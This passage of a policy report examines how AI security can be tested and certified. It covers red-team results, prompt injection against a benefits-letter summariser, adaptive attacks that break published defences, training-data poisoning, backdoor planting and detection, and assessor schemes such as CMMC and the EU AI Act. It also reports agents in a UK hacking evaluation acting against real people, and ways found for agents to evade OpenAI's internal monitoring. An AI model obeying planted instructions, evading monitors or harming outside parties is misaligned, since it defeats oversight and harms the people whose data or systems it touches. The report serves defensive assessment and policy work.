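A comparison between products is reasonably reliable when the same people attack each one with the same aims, budget and access, and develop new attacks for each. The competition with 13 models came fairly close to this, and its ranking of the models is probably more useful than any single percentage it produced. A buyer who has only the suppliers' own brochures should treat a gap between 2 and 5 per cent as uninformative, and ask each supplier to let the same outside team attack its product.

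### How long a result lasts

A test result applies to one version of a system. After the British testers broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times. The institute could not check how well the final configuration held up because the version it received had a configuration problem, The Decoder reports. The six-hour figure therefore describes safeguards that OpenAI has since changed, and the public has no comparable figure for the ones it released.

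Improvements to a model can make old test results misleading. The upgraded Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, so testers who had only repeated those attacks would have wrongly concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

Giving a system new tools affects whether an earlier test result still applies at least as much as changing its model does. The US researchers could test whether a planted instruction would make the agent run a malicious program only because they had given the agent a command line. If the benefits office tests its summariser in March and connects it to the web in April, the March result does not cover a letter that tells the model to open an attacker's web address, even if the model has not changed.

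Offices can do some of this cheaply by keeping every attack that has worked and rerunning the set automatically after each change. This will catch cases where a supplier has accidentally undone an old fix, but it won't find new weaknesses. To find those, the office needs people to write new attacks, at least when the model is replaced or gains access to something new. Few offices can afford this every month, and suppliers of online models may update them more often than that.

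### The testers' reply

Testers defend their work as a way to find faults and make attacks harder, and do not generally claim that it shows a system to be secure. Davies's team passes what it finds to the companies. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," he says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

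Davies reports that the expert work needed to attack some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, which is good evidence that attacks can become harder. It is less clear how much of the rise is due to government testing, since developers have their own red teams and commercial reasons to improve. Seven hours of work is enough to deter someone making one fraudulent benefit claim, but it is very little for a foreign intelligence service or a gang that can reuse the method on thousands of claims.

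Fixes tend to be narrow as well. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks that the institute found on GPT-5.6, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones, according to Penligent. Developers who patch one wording at a time may do little more than keep up with new attacks.

Testing can also do harm. In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. It had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, then resumed most of its work around the start of October. The incident supports better containment, and perhaps less realism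 in some tests. It is a weaker argument against hijacking tests on simulated email, where the agent has no real people to harm.

For the benefits office, the larger gap is that the institutes mostly test leading models and their developers' safeguards. The office runs a summariser built on such a model, with its own instructions, permissions and access to case files. SABER's testers will attack whole systems, but only military ones, so the office, or someone it hires, has to plant instructions in sample letters and see what the summariser does.

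An agency will probably learn most from a test if an attack works. If three hundred attacks fail, people can still argue about who the testers were and what they tried. But if one letter gets the summariser to send the case file to an outside address, this proves that version of the system is vulnerable. The official who has to accept the residual risk can then refuse until somebody removes the summariser's ability to send anything.

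## Whether resistance to attack can be proved or shown

One successful attack proves that a system is vulnerable. Certifying that a system resists attack is harder, because the assessor needs evidence that attacks will fail, including attacks nobody has tried. If someone can prove or convincingly show this for a face matcher or a letter summariser, an assessor can certify that the product resists attack. Otherwise, the assessor can certify only that the supplier followed a process, or that the rest of the system limits the damage when somebody fools the model.

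### A proof that covers small changes to an image

Defences against evasion tend not to last. Researchers report that known attacks fail against a new defence, and then other researchers break it with a stronger attack. Certified robustness is an attempt to end this cycle. A certified classifier comes with a proof that its answer for a given input stays the same for every input within a stated distance. The proof covers all attacks within that distance, including ones not yet invented.

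*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the exact guarantee for randomised smoothing, then the only certified defence that worked on ImageNet, a standard collection of full-sized photographs in 1,000 categories. In randomised smoothing, software makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, has an ordinary model classify them all, and returns the most common answer. The noise masks the attacker's change because it is much larger.

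Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability that the model gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the image by less than

radius = (σ/2)(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>))

Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.1) is about −1.28, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.5) is 0 and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) is about 1.28. If σ is 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> is 0.9 and *p*<sub>B</sub> is 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)), or about 0.64. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

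The proof finds the worst possible model. If an attacker moves the image by a distance *d*, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all models that gave answer A for 90 per cent of the original cloud, the probability of A falls furthest for the one with a flat boundary between its two answers, at right angles to the movement. For that model, the probability falls to Φ(1.28 − *d*/0.5), which reaches 50 per cent when *d* is 0.64. Every other model does at least as well, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about how the model works inside. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

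In practice, nobody can calculate *p*<sub>A</sub> exactly for a neural network. Testers estimate it from a sample of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. They can make that chance as low as they like by taking more copies, but the radius improves only slowly. If the model gives the same answer for all 1,000 copies, a tester who accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of error can certify a radius of about 1.2 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius is about 1.9.

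### What the certificate leaves out

A radius of 0.64 is small. It lets an attacker change one pixel by about 163 of the 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each. A wig that changed 5,000 pixels by 100 levels each would move the image by about 28, more than 40 times as far. More noise gives a larger radius but also hides the details that the model needs. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet show the cost:

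| Radius | Photographs classified correctly with a guarantee | Photographs classified correctly without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The guarantee also covers only the stability of an answer, and a stable answer can be wrong. If the unemployment office's face matcher confidently but wrongly accepts a man in a wig, smoothing would certify that it will still accept him when a few pixels change. Each certificate covers only one photograph, so a buyer can use the percentages in the table to predict results on new photographs only if those resemble the test set.

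### Verifying a network directly

Other researchers try to prove properties of a network without adding noise. Their software calculates upper and lower limits for the values in each layer across the whole set of permitted inputs, then checks whether those limits allow a wrong answer. If the limits are too loose to tell, it divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that an exact answer is NP-hard to find, which means no known method is fast for every network. Tools therefore either approximate or use much more computing power.

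Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 entrants in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consisted of a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. A tool scored 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, a penalty that suits a field where a false proof is worse than no proof. The problems included well-known types of image classifier, but Ladner and colleagues still call verifying neural networks "an open problem".

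Even a correct proof may not fully apply to the running product, because most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. In earlier years the competition allowed for rounding by relaxing the property slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could find a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The organisers tightened this rule in 2026, but an input very close to the boundary can still fall on either side of it, depending on the software that runs the network.

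For language models, even stating what to prove is hard. An engineer can write "no change smaller than ε alters the answer" as a formula, but has no comparable formula for "no letter can make the summariser follow its sender's instructions", because nobody has described mathematically what separates such letters from honest ones.

### Limits on what anyone can promise

When NIST announced the previous edition of the taxonomy, Vassilev warned of "theoretical problems with securing AI algorithms that simply haven't been solved yet". Vassilev and colleagues cite three theoretical results that limit what defenders can achieve. Each result depends on assumptions that a buyer should know about.

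A supplier that cannot make its face matcher answer correctly on altered photographs might add a detector that refuses them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that building such a detector is nearly as hard as making the matcher answer correctly. A detector that works for all changes up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that answers correctly for all changes up to ε/2. When the detector refuses an image, the new classifier searches within ε/2 for an image that the detector accepts, and gives the matcher's answer for that image. There is always one to find, because the unaltered original is within that distance. Any image it finds is also within ε of the original, where the detector accepts only images that the matcher answers correctly.

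The proof is most useful for checking suppliers' claims. It does not show that detection is impossible, and the search could take too much computing to be a practical way to build a product. Suppose a detector handles 90 per cent of images in a standard test set when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. That would imply a classifier that handles 90 per cent at 4 levels, when the best at the time handled about 79 per cent. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already described ways to evade ten detectors.

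**Finding backdoors.** *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. A dishonest company can keep a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the company can plant such a backdoor in any model, and that a buyer who can only send queries will not find an input that reveals it. For some simple kinds of model, they proved that even a buyer with all the parameters and the training data cannot detect the backdoor, because the company has tampered only with the random numbers used in training. Both proofs assume that certain problems in cryptography are too hard to solve in practice.

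Hidden backdoors also undermine certificates of robustness. Even if there were a perfect method for training robust classifiers, a dishonest company could supply a model that looked exactly like a robust one but had an adversarial example close to every input. The buyer could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the company used them, but this is expensive and does not help much when the buyer also relies on the company's expertise. Adding noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, can disable a backdoor if the buyer knows roughly how much the backdoor changes inputs. However, a company that expects the noise can design a backdoor that makes larger changes.

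An outsider who can only slip bad examples into the training data is in a weaker position than a dishonest trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a model can learn a hidden trigger rule from an attacker's labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training. The defender needs full access to the model and examples that contain the trigger, and such examples are hard to get before an attack. The result is therefore more useful to an investigator who has already found some triggers than to an assessor who wants to know whether a backdoor exists.

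**Suppressing bad behaviour.** Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, with the bad part having a small weight α. Text in the style of the bad part makes the model more likely to continue in that style. They proved that, if α is above zero, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part. The number of sentences that suffices is

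(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/*e*) + log 4)

where β measures how different the two parts are and *e* is how close to fully bad behaviour the attacker wants to get. Suppose α is two in a billion, β is 10 and *e* is 0.1, values of α and β within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for the Llama family of models. The formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If the developer makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only 0.7 of a sentence more.

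The theorem assumes that the bad part stays bad after any prompt and that the two parts remain distinguishable as the text gets longer. Nobody can extract these parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used specially trained models as stand-ins in their experiments. The theorem does not apply if training removes a behaviour completely, and a strict limit on prompt length could in principle stop an attacker. The theorem also covers only what the model writes, so it does not affect ordinary software that stops a summariser from sending email.

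*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, again under a cryptographic assumption, that for some models, a filter placed in front of the model will miss some harmful prompts if it runs much faster than the model. An attacker can disguise a harmful request so that the model can decode it but the filter, which runs for less time, cannot.

These theorems give a purchasing department good reason to reject some general promises, such as that a scan will find every backdoor or that a fast filter will stop every harmful prompt. They do not show that a particular face matcher or summariser will fail against a real criminal.

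### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In experiments reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, generally after testing them with fixed lists of old attacks or automated attacks that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, learning from failed attempts, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

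| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell which parts to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
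| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The rates come from different tests, so comparing them does not show which defence is stronger. Comparing them with the results of fixed attacks is more informative. On one set of simulated office tasks, the standard fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2 per cent of the time.

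A supplier could fairly object that these automated attackers had unusual advantages, but those advantages cannot explain all the failures. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked the screening classifiers they could see the classifier's confidence score, which someone sending a letter to a benefits office would not see. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, and did not try to measure how much effort it took to break. But they also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants, who had only limited information about the systems. Between them, the participants broke every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated attack succeeded on 69 per cent of them.

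Nasr and colleagues still see some use for screening classifiers, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. They conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust and can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Has any defence survived since?

Later work mostly supports their conclusion. *PIArena* (2026), which describes a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, reports that defences that did well on one set of tests often failed on others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on a range of defences for one small model. The average of the highest attack success rates rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. The choice of cases may explain part of that rise, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks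 on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had picked as vulnerable.

The strongest models have become more resistant to attack, but they are not immune. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reported tests in which one AI model attacked others. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most resistant target. It resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66 per cent at the largest budget.

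An attack may also fail only because it was poor. *RAISED* (2026) tried an existing adaptive attack on the defence it proposes and on other defences. In most cases the attacking program had no successes to learn from, so it could not improve. The paper does not count these runs as evidence of resistance and claims only that its defence works against fixed attacks.

A filter in ordinary application code withstood a long adaptive test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model under nine defensive set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The filter, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

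The result is encouraging but narrow, because the researchers had planted the secrets and so knew what the filter had to look for. A benefits office could use a similar filter to block claim numbers and bank details, but recognising a paraphrased account of a claimant's illness would be much harder.

It is less clear how well the more ambitious designs that put controls outside the model, such as CaMeL, will resist attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) proposes a way to test them with attackers who know the security policy and look for gaps in it. It describes the outcome of a strong test of this kind as still unknown.

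### Poisoning a large model with 250 documents

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger training sets therefore seemed to give developers some protection, because an attacker would have to supply more documents. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

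Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The documents were designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

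The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. A supplier therefore cannot show that its model is safe from poisoning by showing that nearly all of its data is clean.

The experiment does not show that an outsider could poison a finished commercial product this way. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated behaviours may need more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

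### What TrojAI learned about finding backdoors

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, spent several years on detecting backdoors in trained models. In its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, testers at NIST prepared collections of models, some with backdoors, and research teams submitted programs to tell them apart. The teams could not see the final test models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the more successful method, but it needs much more computing.

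Some detectors did extremely well on the backdoors they were built to find. In one round with language models, the best four scored 1.0 on a measure where 1.0 means perfect separation of clean and backdoored models and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every trigger in that round worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When researchers ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result fell to roughly the level of guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, and weaker triggers made little difference in an earlier round on question answering. But an attacker who can try many times, such as a benefits fraudster, does not need a trigger that works every time.

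Detection also depended on details that a defender would not know. One simple detector averaged 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, but only 0.865 when the planted response could come anywhere later in the text.

Clean models also caused false alarms. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural" trojans. The buyer of a face matcher may care little whether a pair of glasses fools it because of a planted flaw or an accidental one, but an assessor certifying that nobody tampered with the model needs to tell the difference.

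Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because part of it may remain after treatment. They describe large language models as "a security crisis", since there are too many possible triggers to search. The programme did not cover agents or models with more than seven billion parameters, so its best scores are weak evidence about the products that governments are now buying.

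### Which claims the evidence supports

The answer to whether anyone can demonstrate resistance depends on the attack:

| Attack | What evidence can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to a digital image | A proof that no change below a stated size alters the answer for a given image | That the answer is correct, or that larger changes will fail |
| Disguises and other physical changes | A measured success rate for the disguises tested | That a new disguise will fail |
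| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | A measured success rate for skilled, adaptive attackers with a stated budget | That the model resists such attacks in general |
| Poisoning by outsiders | Records of where the data came from, and tests for known triggers | That a large share of clean data makes the model safe |
| Backdoors planted by the trainer | Checks on how the trainer produced the model | That a scan has ruled out every backdoor |

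Suppliers might reply that this standard is unfair, because nobody can prove that a safe is burglar-proof either. Safe certifiers instead state how long a safe withstood a team with particular tools. An assessor could do something similar for a summariser, and the figures for Gemini 4 Argon at different query budgets are a step towards this.

A certificate for a summariser would need an earlier expiry date than one for a safe, because new methods of prompt injection spread quickly while drills improve slowly. Unlike a safe, a model can also contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only its maker can trigger. An assessor can at present certify how the supplier obtained its data and trained the model, but not that the model has no backdoor.

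## Who should assess AI security

The supplier of the unemployment office's face matcher can test the product in-house, hire a private auditor, apply to an accredited certification body, or submit the product to a government assessor. Since nobody can prove that the matcher will resist every disguise, whoever assesses it has to choose which attacks to try and decide when the evidence is good enough.

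The best case for the supplier's own declaration is that its engineers have the parameters and the training records, and can repeat a test on the day they change the model. A private auditor has less reason than the supplier to want the product to pass, and a buyer can look for one with a particular skill, such as attacking language models. An accredited body is an auditor whose competence and impartiality another organisation has checked, so a buyer who has never heard of it has some reason to trust its certificate. A government assessor takes no fee from the supplier, may know about attacks from intelligence reports, and can demand access if the law allows it.

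The table gives a rough judgement of how the four usually compare.

| Assessor | Independence | Access | Skill | Cost to the supplier | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | None | Complete | Knows the product, may be poor at attacking it | Lowest | Days |
| Private auditor | Partial, since the supplier usually chooses and pays | Whatever the contract allows | Varies widely | Medium to high | Weeks |
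| Accredited body | Partial, but somebody checks the checker | Set by the scheme's rules | Tested, though often in auditing more than attacking | High | Months if there is a queue |
| Government | High towards the supplier, lower towards ministers | Depends on law or consent | High in a few small teams | Low, because taxpayers pay | Slow for more than a few systems |

### Three kinds of assessor in one scheme

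The US Defense Department has more experience than most organisations in choosing who assesses security. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) uses company declarations, private assessors and government inspectors. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act names CMMC as a framework to build on for AI.

At first, contractors that held sensitive but unclassified information for the Department of Defense only had to promise to meet 110 security requirements from NIST's SP 800-171, and nobody checked before awarding the contract. According to the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020), the rule that introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a contractor could handle the information with some requirements unmet as long as it had a plan to meet them, and the plan had no enforceable deadline. The department's inspector general found in 2019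 that contractors were not meeting the requirements consistently. The department could not inspect about 220,000 contractors every three years with its own staff, so it turned to private assessors.

After a revision in 2024, the scheme has three levels, which GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes:

- **Level 1:** companies with basic contract information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements.
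- **Level 2:** companies with more sensitive information have to meet all 110. Some assess themselves, but those whose information is defence-related need an accredited private assessor every three years.
- **Level 3:** companies with the most critical unclassified information have to meet 24 further requirements, and government inspectors assess them.

This is a sensible way to allocate scarce inspectors. The private assessor firms must also pass a government assessment before they can certify anyone.

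In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but MORSECORP did not correct the official record until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Prosecutors can punish a false declaration, but in this case they needed a whistleblower to report it, and the military relied on the false score for more than two years.

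### Why the Pentagon suspended the audits

The second phase of CMMC would have made private assessments a condition of many contracts from 10 November 2026, but the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended it on 13 July. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blames "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defence work. *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (Stone, 2026) reports that small suppliers had complained of costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for an audit.

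There were also too few assessors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* that more than 100,000 companies needed an assessment and about 100 firms could provide one. Because each company needed an assessment every three years, each firm would have had to complete about 330 a year, or more than one every working day. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), a contractors' group that supported the suspension, argued that the shortage was pushing up prices.

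In March, GAO had already reported that department officials had not worked out what to do if private assessors could not meet demand. The officials replied that this was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement. GAO pointed out that frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the scheme.

The cost figures are less clear than the shortage. The Small Business Administration puts the cost of compliance at about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). On these figures, a firm that assesses itself still spends roughly two thirds as much, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Most of the money pays for the security itself, which the contracts require in either case. The department's estimates for an assessment alone ranged from $4,042 to $117,768,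 depending on the type.

### What the scheme's defenders answered

The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits CMMC's assessors, replied to the department in August. It has an obvious interest in the scheme, but its argument deserves an answer. It argues that the department will keep using contractors and cannot leave their security to chance. The department has already tried declarations, which failed even with the threat of prosecution, and it has too few inspectors of its own, so private certification is the only option left.

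The Cyber AB also had evidence from its own experience. It admits that the self-assessments it did before government inspectors came "lacked the necessary rigor". It blames a conflict of interest, since the staff who run a company's security also report on it, and any fault they find may look like their own failure.

Its answer on capacity is weaker. About 2,000 contractors have obtained Level 2 certificates since early 2025, and it expects to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. It counts more than 1,100 certified assessors, and each assessment needs at least three, which makes about 370 teams. To cover 100,000 companies in three years, each team would have to finish an assessment every four days, including weekends. The Cyber AB proposes teams of two and quicker background checks. Teams of two would have about six days per assessment, which is still very short for checking 110 requirements.

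In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department, also defended the scheme and opposed loosening the standard.

By September the Defense Department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, acknowledged that it still had to find a way to prove that contractors follow the rules. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's reform task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in late October. During the pause the department is relying on self-assessments and some government-led assessments, but its own *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology*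 (2020) gives self-assessed scores a confidence level of "Low".

A similar scheme for AI would also have difficulty finding qualified assessors and keeping tests affordable. CMMC's assessors check safeguards for data, such as whether staff need a second proof of identity to log in. They can do this well without knowing how to hijack a letter summariser, and fewer people have both skills. The Cyber AB wants CMMC to include attacks by outside testers, but only if the government makes them affordable.

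Certification can also discourage improvements, because a contractor that significantly alters a certified network has to buy a complete new assessment. AI suppliers change their models far more often than most companies rebuild their networks. The Cyber AB's remedy is a "delta" assessment that covers only what has changed. This could work for AI if the assessor also reran the earlier attacks on the whole system.

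### Britain wants competent assessors before certificates

The British government decided to develop the assessors first. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain and identified four obstacles to a trustworthy market. Buyers could not easily tell good assurance from bad. Assessors lacked some of the necessary skills, which range from machine learning to law and auditing. Developers were reluctant to give assessors enough information about their systems. Methods for testing AI were not keeping up with the technology.

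The department considered certifying people, certifying assurance processes, and accrediting the firms that provide assurance. It preferred to start with people, through a professional certification or registration scheme. Certifying a process requires an agreed standard, and many standards for AI assurance were still immature. In the roadmap, the department assigned a group of professional bodies and other organisations to prepare a voluntary code of ethics, then a description of the skills an assessor needs and guidance on access to information. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with the first awards planned for spring 2026.

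CMMC's troubles support the British order of work, since a certificate is of little use if nobody is available to award it. But a professional register would leave the main conflict of interest in place, because even a skilled and honest assessor of the face matcher depends on its supplier for the fee and usually for the next contract. A voluntary code also gives the assessor no right to see the parameters. The benefits office could write that right into its contract with the supplier without waiting for a profession to form.

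ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how an organisation manages AI. It adds to the general rules for certification bodies, for instance by specifying what auditors must know about AI, which should make it harder for a firm with no knowledge of AI to sell certificates. However, these bodies audit how a company manages AI and do not assess how well its models resist attack.

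### The EU mostly lets providers assess themselves

The EU's AI Act is often described as a certification regime, but most of the high-risk uses it lists do not need an outside assessor. Article 43 of the Act sets the routes:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
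| Biometrics, where those standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and access to public benefits | The provider |
| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever those rules require, often a notified body |

A notified body is an assessor that a member state has designated and reported to the European Commission. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

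If the benefits office used its summariser to judge who is eligible, the supplier would assess its own resistance to hidden instructions. The face matcher is not on the high-risk list. A system that picks faces out of a crowd would need assessment by a notified body for now, because the Commission has not yet cited a harmonised standard on cybersecurity. Once a full set of standards is in place, the provider can choose to do the assessment itself. Better standards may thus lead to fewer outside assessments, so it is more important that prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard, has strict rules on testing.

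Where a notified body does take part, the Act gives it good access. Under Annex VII, it can see the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can also get the model's parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. Few private auditors could negotiate this much access. However, the provider still chooses and pays the notified body.

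The EU could face a smaller version of CMMC's shortage of assessors. Notified bodies for AI need legal designation and staff who understand attacks on models, and the first high-risk rules apply from December 2027. The EU has limited demand for these bodies by letting providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. This avoids a queue but relies on the providers' own declarations.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

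An outside tester usually sees only what the developer decides to show. In October 2026, however, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises not to veto METR's reports but keeps the right to require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

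OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (2026) reserves the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Some limits on publication are reasonable, because a report that explains an unfixed weakness would help attackers. But readers cannot tell a redaction that protects users from one that protects the company. A fixed limit on how long publication can be delayed, and a note of how much the company removed and why, would partly solve this.

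There is early evidence that outside assessors can find faults when they have close access to a developer's systems. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes how two outside researchers spent three weeks testing the software that OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring one kind of training run at all. An outsider who could only query a finished model would have had little chance of discovering the unmonitored runs. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs for its most capable models.

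Both companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, and the six companies' promise to the White House to hire safety auditors by the end of the year was also voluntary. Illinois, however, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the state's July 2026 law as the first with this requirement. The 2028 start leaves a little over a year to find qualified auditors with no financial ties to the few companies they will audit. The law does not cover a small firm that builds a summariser on one of those companies' models.

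### Proposals for a federal assessor

Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.

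A federal assessor with legal powers would not depend on developers' consent, which limits both the British and the American testing institutes, but it might still lack enough skilled staff. It would also make the government responsible for the result, and officials who had approved a model might be slow to admit they had missed something.

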